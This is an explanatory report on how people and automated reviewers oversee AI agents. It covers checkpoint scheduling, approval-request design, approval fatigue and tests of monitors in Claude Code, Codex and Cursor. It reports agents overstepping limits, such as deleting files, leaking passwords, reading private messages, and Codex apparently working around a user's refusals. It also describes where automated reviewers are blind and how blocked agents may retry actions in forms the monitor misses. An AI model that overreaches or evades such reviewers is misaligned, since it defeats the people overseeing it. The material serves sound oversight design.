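Zhou and colleagues give a five-step example with success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming the work, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time, which we can call a minute. Suppose the user has just confirmed step 3 and must decide whether to check next after step 4 or after step 5.

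First we need the cost from step 4, where the only option is to check step 5. The check takes a minute. There is a 15% chance that step 5 is wrong, in which case the user spends a minute inspecting it, the agent spends a minute redoing it, and the user has to check again:

*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × [1 + 1 + *V*(4)] ≈ 1.53

Now suppose the user waits until step 5. If step 4 was wrong, which has a 15% chance, it takes one minute to inspect it and two to redo both steps, and the user is back at step 3. There is a 12.75% chance that step 4 was right and step 5 wrong. Then it takes two minutes to inspect both steps and one to redo step 5, and the user is back at step 4:

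*T*(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × [1 + 2 + *T*(3, 5)] + 0.1275 × [2 + 1 + 1.53] ≈ 2.39

If the user checks after step 4 instead, there is an 85% chance that it is right and only the cost from step 4 remains:

*T*(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × [1 + 1 + *T*(3, 4)] ≈ 3.06

This assumes the user checks after step 4 again if the first attempt fails. Switching to the other plan at that point reduces the time to 2.96, which is still more than 2.39. It's therefore quicker to let the agent finish both steps, because the extra check would take more time than it saves in rework.

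Where to check depends on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated task of 16 steps, the method placed checks after nearly every step when each step succeeded at most 70% of the time, and only at the end when each step succeeded 99% of the time. When four steps in the middle were less reliable, it placed more of the checks there.

### Does the schedule work for people?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent while it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. Checking along the way reduced the average time from about 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred it.

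Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early errors. Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but by only about 2% when the mistake came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the checks made the task 4.5% slower. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because participants had fewer steps to think about.

The experiment probably made the checks look somewhat better than they would in practice. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, but the accuracy rates used to plan the schedules imply errors in only about two-thirds of tasks, and extra checks on error-free tasks just take time. The method also assumes that a person who checks will find any error, but the eight participants in the earlier study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, sometimes because they expected the agent to correct it later.

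A more serious limitation for direct-acting systems is that the formula counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. An agent can replace a wrong item in a shopping cart, but it can't take back an email that a supplier has already read. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest future work on mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

If step 5 of their example sent an email and the user checked only after that step, an average of 0.35 wrong emails would go out per task, counting repeated attempts. Also checking after step 4 would lower the average to 0.18 but add 0.67 minutes. The extra check is worth making if a wrong email does more harm than losing about four minutes, as many would. The user could prevent the remaining wrong emails only by reading the finished draft before it goes out.

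### Checkpoints for the shop

The assistant's monthly order might have six steps: it reads the sales records, estimates what the shop needs, chooses a supplier, drafts the order, sends it and updates the stock list. The best place for an early check is after the estimate, because the later steps depend on it. The owner can compare one number with the till records in less than a minute. If the order is for more than 6 boxes, the standing rule already requires a second check of the draft before it is sent.

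The stock list needs some protection too, because the assistant will read its own entries next month. The assistant could mark each figure as an estimate until somebody counts the boxes, so that neither it nor the accountant mistakes a guess for a fact. If the owner has several shops, it would be sensible to try a new ordering rule in one for a month before copying it to the rest.

At each checkpoint, the owner should check both what has changed and the assistant's account of it. The most common error in Zhou and colleagues' study of real agents was a mismatch between the two. In one case, the agent's activity list said it had clicked July 4 as the start of a hotel stay, but the screenshot showed July 9, so someone who read only the list would have approved the wrong dates.

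## Designing the approval request

Once the shop owner has decided that the assistant must ask before placing a large order, someone has to design the request. If the screen shows only "Allow the assistant to place an order?", the owner may well approve 40 boxes of candles because nothing looks wrong.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products and found approval requests in 15 of them. It divides the design of these requests into six choices: what the person approves, how much one answer covers, what triggers the request, which answers the person can give, how the product limits fatigue, and what information it shows.

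*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, for example by deleting them or leaking passwords. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, for instance by switching on a mode that skips approval requests. In 31, the request didn't contain enough information to judge the action. At least six reports involved both problems.

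These figures don't measure how often requests fail, because people rarely post about the ones that worked, and 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses without any demonstrated harm. But they do suggest that designers should worry about people turning requests off as well as misreading them. A longer, more detailed request may reduce misreading but also give people another reason to turn requests off.

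### How much one answer covers

What the person approves and how far the answer reaches are separate choices in Wang and colleagues' scheme, but it's easier to consider them together:

| One answer covers | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| A single action, such as one order | The owner can see exactly what will happen | There are many requests, and each may look fine alone |
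| A batch, such as the day's orders | The owner is interrupted once and still sees every order | It's easy to overlook one bad order among twenty |
| A plan, such as restocking for Christmas | The owner can stop a wrong approach before the work starts | The plan may leave out quantities and prices |
| A category, such as all candle orders | Routine orders need no further requests | Unusual orders need none either |
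| Everything until the end of the session | There are almost no interruptions | The owner agrees before knowing what the assistant will do |

Most products that request approval do so for single commands or calls. Devin, a programming agent, requests approval of its plan and again when the code is ready for review. The user can catch a wrong approach at the first request and wrong details at the second.

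People's preferences are only a rough guide to how often an agent should ask for approval. In the checkpoint experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip, and a single check at the end of trivial ones, such as adding groceries to a cart. But they expected few checks on tasks that seemed simple, and then got frustrated when the agent made mistakes on them.

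Under a broad approval, an agent can stay within its permissions and still do things that nobody wanted, which narrower approvals mostly prevent. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they deal with agents' requests. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. The shop owner would run the same risk by approving "emails to suppliers", which would also let the assistant accept a new contract. If one approval has to cover many actions, it should set limits, such as candle orders from one supplier, up to 6 boxes each and 12 a month.

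### What should trigger a request

The simplest trigger is every action. It doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of risk, but it produces the most requests. Designers have several ways to be more selective, and each can miss something:

- *Leaving a sandbox.* A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files and systems an agent can reach. The agent works freely inside it and asks before doing anything outside. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this reduced the number of requests in Claude Code by 84%. However, an agent can still destroy files inside the sandbox, and if ordinary work keeps requiring access to things outside it, users may turn the sandbox off. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was too strict, too loose or both.
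- *Matching a list of dangerous commands.* People can read the list and predict what will trigger a request. But the list is unlikely to include every way to delete a file. In 52 of the file reports, a filter failed because it looked at the wording of a command instead of its effect.
- *A high estimated risk.* The research system RTBAS estimates the risk of each action and asks only about the risky ones. In controlled tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. That's an impressive result, but it concerns attacks. An agent that misreads the shop's sales figures isn't under attack, and its order for 40 boxes may look perfectly ordinary.
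- *The agent's own uncertainty.* This can work when an instruction is ambiguous. It fails when the agent is confidently wrong.

A fixed rule that the user sets, such as asking about every order above 6 boxes, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require the software to judge anything. But the user has to choose the threshold, and some users can't write such rules or won't take the time.

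*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports that users of the products tested in May and June 2026 often had to choose between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer that they could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, asked for approval of every action that its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance.

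Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. This is a reason to base approval triggers on an action's effect and how unusual it is, and to tell the person why approval is needed. For example, an owner who reads "ten times your usual order" knows immediately what to check.

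### Which answers to offer

Many approval requests offer only "allow" and "deny". Those options are enough when the whole action is right or wrong, but not when an agent tries to order 40 boxes of candles for a shop that needs 4. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets people edit an action before approving it. The shop's owner could change 40 to 4 without having to refuse the order and explain why.

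Letting people approve with a comment helps when a fault is hard to correct in a form. An owner reviewing a plan might write "use up the old stock first", which changes several later steps. Comments take more effort, so they suit plans better than routine orders.

The most common extra option in the products that Wang and colleagues reviewed is to remember an approval, usually through a button such as "always allow". This saves time, but people can allow much more than they intend. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a request that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, made after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a long script and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. Accepting that offer could have let Codex edit other files later without asking.

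Permissions granted in this way tend to accumulate. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents let users change permissions later, but users have to remember granting them. A better button for the shop would be "allow orders of up to 6 boxes from this supplier until the end of the month", because the permission covers only what the owner has seen and then expires.

Designers also need to decide what a refusal means. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was fixing a program with Codex and refused several of its requests. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought Codex had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with them.

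After a refusal, the user often wants the assistant to try another approach. If the owner won't let the assistant read the bank statement, it can still look for the invoice in the email inbox. But if the owner refuses 40 boxes from the candle maker because the shop doesn't need them, the assistant shouldn't order 40 from somebody else, or place seven orders small enough to go through without approval. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

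For this to work, the second kind of refusal has to change what the software permits. In 77 of the file reports, a restriction on one of the agent's tools didn't apply to shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. An agent that couldn't read a file with its reading tool could print the contents with a command. If the owner chooses "no more candles this month", the software should block candle orders from every supplier and through every tool.

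### Asking less often

People get less careful when they see many similar requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approve by default, and only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. The true figures may be worse, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. But the participants were volunteers recruited partly through online communities, so people with strong feelings about permissions may be overrepresented.

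Some products prevent fatigue by removing requests, either for a session or permanently, but this also removes the check. Other systems try to learn which requests a user would approve. One such system predicted people's decisions correctly 85.1% of the time, according to Wang and colleagues, so it got about one in seven wrong. Even a perfect prediction could be a bad basis for permission, because it might only predict that a tired person will click "allow". For the same reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. One interviewee admitted approving requests without much thought because of deadlines.

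Yan, who tested standing rules with users, suggests that after repeated approvals the system should propose a narrow rule, which the user must confirm. This seems safe enough if the proposal includes examples of what the rule would allow and comes at a quiet moment, because an owner rushing to open the shop would probably click through that question too.

Another approach is to let the agent work on a copy and have the person review the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent the effects of each command and lets it go back to an earlier state. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the agents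 succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less often.

This would work well for the shop's stock list and draft orders, which the owner could review together at the end of the day. It can't help with a sent email or a completed payment. YoloFS still asks for approval before an agent reads a sensitive file, because reading a password can't be undone. The final review can also become long, and a tired owner might accept 30 changes as carelessly as 30 separate requests.

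### What the person needs to see

The least informative approval requests don't describe the action at all. Many others show the raw command, which helps only people who can read it, and doesn't always help them. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a short and familiar command that runs whatever code is in setup.py. The person approving it needs to know what that code will change, which the command doesn't show.

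Products mostly use their better displays for less common kinds of request. Wang and colleagues found the most information in before-and-after comparisons of files and in plans, and usually the least in requests about single commands, which are by far the most common kind.

Earlier actions can matter as much as the current one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes four versions of an approval request. The first is a conventional request without the action's details, and the second adds them. The third also includes the rules that apply and a chronological log of earlier actions. The fourth contains the same facts as the third but organises them around the actions' cumulative consequences.

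Suppose the assistant asks to order 6 boxes of candles for the fourth time this month. The order looks fine on its own. In a log, the owner would have to find the other three orders among the emails and stock corrections and add them up. A line in the approval request reading "this brings the month's total to 24 boxes; you usually sell 4" saves the owner that work. But somebody has to decide in advance which totals matter, so the request will leave out any total nobody thought of.

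Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests also show whether an action can be undone and how. The type of action is a poor guide to this, since deleting a file is harmless if there is a backup but may be a disaster otherwise. In the file reports where the outcome was known, 31% of the losses were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly permanent. A message such as "You can restore this for 30 days" is therefore more useful than a general warning about deletion, if someone has checked that the backup works.

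The person also needs to see how the action relates to the task. In the survey, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit what they had asked for. By the time the assistant requests approval, the person may have to recall an instruction they gave days earlier, so it helps to show that instruction next to the action.

An approval request can easily contain more than people will read. About 42% of the people surveyed said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or given too much information. It makes sense to put a few decisive facts first and the rest behind a link.

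### Yan's experiment with requests and standing rules

If approval requests tire people, they might do better to set rules in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day as it sorted emails, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages.

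The participants worked in three groups. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model had already allowed eight necessary actions, and participants approved or refused the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

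| | Approved every action | Model filtered requests | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with the model's filter (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so the other two groups didn't do better by refusing everything.

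Participants set 140 rules, of which 16 were "never", 10 were "allow" and 114 were "ask", which left the decision until a request came up. The 35 people in this group each faced seven cases of overreach, 245 in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants received the other 199 as requests and approved 133, or two-thirds.

A preference for "ask" is understandable, because three of the four categories included both necessary actions and overreach, and "never" would have blocked the necessary ones. In the fourth category, private information, every action was overreach, so "never" would have had no downside. 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" there, but they didn't know what the assistant would attempt.

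It's harder to explain why they then approved so much more than the other groups did. The following table shows the share of people asked about each action who approved it:

| Overreach | Approved every action | Model filtered requests | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
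| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Part of the gap exists because the assistant didn't ask people who had chosen "never" for private information, and they were probably the most cautious. But this can't explain the whole difference. In the whole group, including people with "never" and "allow" rules, the assistant read the private messages of 19 out of 35 people (54%), compared with 12 out of 34 (35%) in the group that approved every action.

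Fatigue doesn't explain it either, since the people who got the most requests blocked the most overreach. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had dealt with the risks, but we can't confirm this from Yan's data. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so users' feeling of control isn't evidence that they're protected.

Approving overreach wasn't necessarily a mistake. Yan defined overreach by what the task required, and a traveller may be glad of a $12 insurance policy they forgot to request. The call to the airport looks more like good service than a violation. But participants had answered questions about similar actions before the task began, and they approved 24 of the 56 requests for kinds of action to which they had answered "never". They may have changed their minds or given the requests little thought.

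The setting limits what we can conclude about real use. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and no real money or messages were at stake. Eighteen requests are too few to produce the fatigue that builds up over months. Rules might also save more time in real use, because people set them once and could benefit every day. Since the three designs differed in several ways, the experiment can't show that writing one's own rules caused the weaker protection.

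Another problem is that Yan's software assigned only the earlier participants at random. Later recruits all went into the group that set rules, to bring its size closer to that of the other groups, and they may have differed from the earlier participants. When Yan repeated the analysis without them, the gap between the rule-setting group and the group that approved every action was even larger, at 25 percentage points (9.8 to 40.2).

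That's reassuring, but only 16 of the 94 people in this smaller sample had set rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. A group that small would be very unlikely if the software had assigned people to each group with equal probability. More people may have abandoned the version with the extra step, and those who stayed may have been more willing to click through things.

Even so, the experiment makes a strong case against treating "ask" as the safe middle option, since asking only postpones the decision. It also shows that a good filter isn't enough, because the model referred every case of overreach to the participants and they still approved nearly half.

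Yan recommends showing people how often "ask" would interrupt them, and for what kinds of action, before they choose it. Narrower categories might also make it easier to commit to a firm rule. The shop owner can't reasonably choose "never spend money" but can easily accept "never pay into a new bank account".

### A poor and a good request for the candle order

Suppose the assistant has misread the sales records again and wants to set up a monthly order for 40 boxes of candles. A poor request might look like this:

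> **Allow the assistant to use "place_order"?**
>
> Reason: restock candles before the price rise.
>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Deny]

The reason is sensible, so the owner will probably click "allow", although the request omits the quantity and the fact that the order will repeat. "Always allow" would let the assistant order anything from anyone.

A good request for the same order might look like this:

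> **Order 40 boxes of candles every month?**
>
> You usually order 4. The till shows 4 boxes sold last month, and 3 are left in stock.
>
> **Amount:** $480 a month (40 boxes at $12 each)
>
> **Recipient:** the candle maker, using the same bank account as last time
>
> **Recurrence:** every month, starting today, until you cancel
>
> **Can you undo it?** You can cancel this month's order for free until noon tomorrow. After that, the supplier may refuse a return or charge a fee.
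>
> **If you don't answer:** the assistant will order nothing, and this request will expire on Friday at 5 pm. The price goes up by 10% on Monday, which adds $4.80 to an order of 4 boxes.
>
> **Your instruction:** "Keep candles in stock."
>
> [Approve as shown] [Change the order] [Refuse this order] [No more candles this month]

The mistake is now obvious even to an owner who reads only the first two lines. Without the last line, about the price, the approaching deadline would pressure the owner to approve, even though waiting costs less than $5.

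The software should take the amount, recipient and recurrence directly from the order it's about to send, and the sales figure from the till. Otherwise the request could repeat the assistant's mistake. The approval should apply only to the order on the screen, so if the assistant changes the quantity or the supplier afterwards, it has to ask again.

If the owner doesn't answer, no order goes out. That is the right default here because the shop can manage without more candles for a few days, but it might be wrong for a request to move milk out of a broken fridge. For easily reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown with a chance to cancel.

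The good request takes perhaps half a minute to read, which is reasonable for the few orders above 6 boxes but excessive for an order of 2.

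## Testing whether human and automated reviewers catch bad actions

Even a well-designed request protects the shop only if the owner refuses the bad orders, and ordinary use doesn't show how often the owner does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for single actions, and suggests that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the figure doesn't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the actions were harmless.

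An *automated reviewer* is a model or program that allows, blocks or refers an agent's actions in place of a person. It can approve an even larger share of actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of the actions it receives, yet stopped 90.3% of the overreach in a test with constructed cases. A reviewer's approval rate is therefore a very poor guide to the share of bad actions it catches. Measuring that share requires knowing which actions were bad.

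### Planting a bad action

The simplest way to test whether a reviewer catches bad actions is to plant one, as in the test for people who read advice. Whoever maintains the shop's assistant could let it make a few ordinary requests and then show the owner a planted order for 40 boxes of candles. The ordering tool must not place this order even if the owner approves it. The tester records the owner's decision, how long it took and how many requests came before it.

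A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so the tester must also count how many harmless actions the reviewer refuses.

To test whether people catch fewer bad actions as requests pile up, the tester should plant the bad action at a random point, for instance after 5, 25 or 75 requests. Otherwise, the people who reach request 75 may be those who click fastest, and a low catch rate among them might reflect the kind of people they are rather than fatigue.

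An automated reviewer can take the same test, and can easily judge each action several times. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe doing this at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. If their reviewer allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, its instructions were usually too vague.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

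Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%). Claude Code's automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
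| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is 6 more than the 937 the reviewer caught alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, rather than 6. Perhaps the commands the reviewer missed also looked the most harmless to people.

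The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked. If a company had sent every blocked command to them for a final decision, they would have stopped only 137. These testers didn't know that the reviewer had objected, and people who did know would presumably look harder. But a product that presents a blocked action as an ordinary request could lose most of the protection the reviewer provides.

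The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear, so some of the drop may reflect differences between people with long and short sessions.

Fatigue can't be the main explanation, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A product that made half as many requests of the same kind might still get poor results.

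The 13.6% figure may not apply to people in general. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic, which sells the automated reviewer, doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated should be more careful than usual. These problems seem unlikely to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points, at least for clearly dangerous commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

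### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of single actions. Part of this difference is unrelated to attention, since people may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, while a routine command leaves little to disagree about. Still, people seem to engage more when they can see what the agent is trying to achieve.

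Many users have also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Planted requests don't measure this, because they only test how people respond to the requests they see. If someone refuses 13.6% of the dangerous actions they are asked about, but is asked about only half of them, they catch less than 7% of all dangerous actions.

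The best evidence on how reviewers' habits change over months comes from people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed such code at least ten times. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of the reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

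The submissions weren't getting smaller, and reviewers in the same projects became less likely to approve code written by people, so reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified. The median time before a review arrived also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they think reflects a growing backlog more than slower reading. Planting faults in the code would have shown whether the lighter reviews missed more of them.

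*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a different measure, which developers at Anthropic use for their own code. They look for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes that have to be reversed. This measures actual damage, but only damage that somebody notices, so an undetected leak of customer data wouldn't count as a failure.

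### How automated reviewers work

Most of what Claude Code does never reaches its automated reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review, since the user can inspect and undo the edits later. A second model reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on a test of overreach. But without this information, if the shop owner writes "cancel my order" and the assistant cancels order 5512, the reviewer can't tell whether that number came from the supplier's records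 or the assistant made it up.

The reviewer applies more than twenty rules against destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing checks or interfering with other people's work. It's supposed to interpret permission narrowly, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. By default, Anthropic has it trust only the agent's working folder and the project's connected online repositories. An organisation has to list anything else it wants the reviewer to trust.

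Each action first gets a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. The model reasons about the action and decides again only if this check flags it. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both steps together blocked 0.4%. The second step also let more bad actions through, raising the miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%.

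Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce more false alarms than catches. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. If every block led to an approval request, the user would get about 48 requests, five in six of them for harmless actions.

When the reviewer in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. This saves the user many interruptions, but it also gives the agent another chance to do the same thing in a form the reviewer doesn't recognise. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code therefore goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is available.

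OpenAI's reviewer handles only actions outside Codex's sandbox. To illustrate how this works inside the company, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user got 3 requests instead of 720.

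That is a very large reduction in workload, but the numbers don't measure safety. They don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, or whether Codex did anything harmful inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act where the reviewer never looks.

Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, which helps when a command runs a script that may be dangerous. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of staff sessions, along with dangerous cases they invented, but they don't report what share of the dangerous actions it caught.

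| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Actions outside the sandbox | Actions that the sandbox and the list of permitted commands don't settle |
| How often it blocks | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| When the user decides | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After some refusals, if Codex finds no safer way | After some blocks |
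| Reported catch rate | 83% of 52 real cases, 89% of 1,053 planted commands | 90.3% of constructed cases of overreach | None |

The catch rates come from different tests, so they can't show which reviewer is best. Each company also tested its own product.

### When the reviewer doesn't know the rule

In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

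An outside test produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 deliberately vague tasks to each of three agents: Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. One task was to delete old files from a series of experiments, with no indication of whose files were meant. Under the test's answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files.

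Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). These figures can't be used to rank the products because each reviewer judged a different agent's actions.

The result differs from the 89% in Anthropic's study largely because the two tests counted different things as bad actions. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands. In the test by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 bad actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so no reviewer could have applied it without guessing. The user might have known the rule, though, which is a good reason to ask the user about some actions. The shop owner, for example, knows which supplier's emails belong to a colleague, even if the assistant was never told.

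It would be better still to tell the agent at the start what it may change. Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying this to each request and gave the reviewers the same actions again. The reviewers approved between 8% and 26% of the 132 forbidden actions, down from between 67% and 92%, and blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

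Using a stronger model helped much less. The Codex and Qwen Code reviewers missed no fewer bad actions. Claude Code's reviewer missed fewer, but only because the stronger model declined to answer in the second step, and the software treats a missing answer as a block.

If the owner wants the assistant to clear out old orders, it's worth adding "only mine, and only those more than a year old". The sentences added in the experiment came from the answer key and left nothing out, but real users will forget some of their own rules. Stating a rule isn't always enough. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, mostly because the damage seemed limited or reversible, so important rules should be standing rules that software enforces.

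Deliberate attempts to fool automated reviewers also still succeed sometimes, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating theirs as a guarantee of security.

### Comparing real sessions

To see how much harm occurs in real work, which planted commands can't show, Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

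Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

The percentages only describe sessions that Anthropic's systems had already flagged, so they don't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind. If the systems flag 100 of each, about 6 manual sessions and 2 auto mode sessions contain serious harm. But if they flag 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, the counts are about 6 manual and 7 auto mode, and auto mode looks slightly worse. The comparison reverses once auto mode sessions are flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't publish the two flagging rates. If auto mode sessions are flagged less often, auto mode's advantage is larger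 than the percentages indicate.

People also choose which mode to use. Someone working on a live database may prefer to approve each action, so manual sessions could contain more harm simply because the work is riskier. But auto mode sessions may run longer, giving more opportunities for something to go wrong. This comparison is therefore weak support for auto mode. The planted commands are stronger evidence because both reviewers judged the same ones.

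### Should people stop approving, or approve differently?

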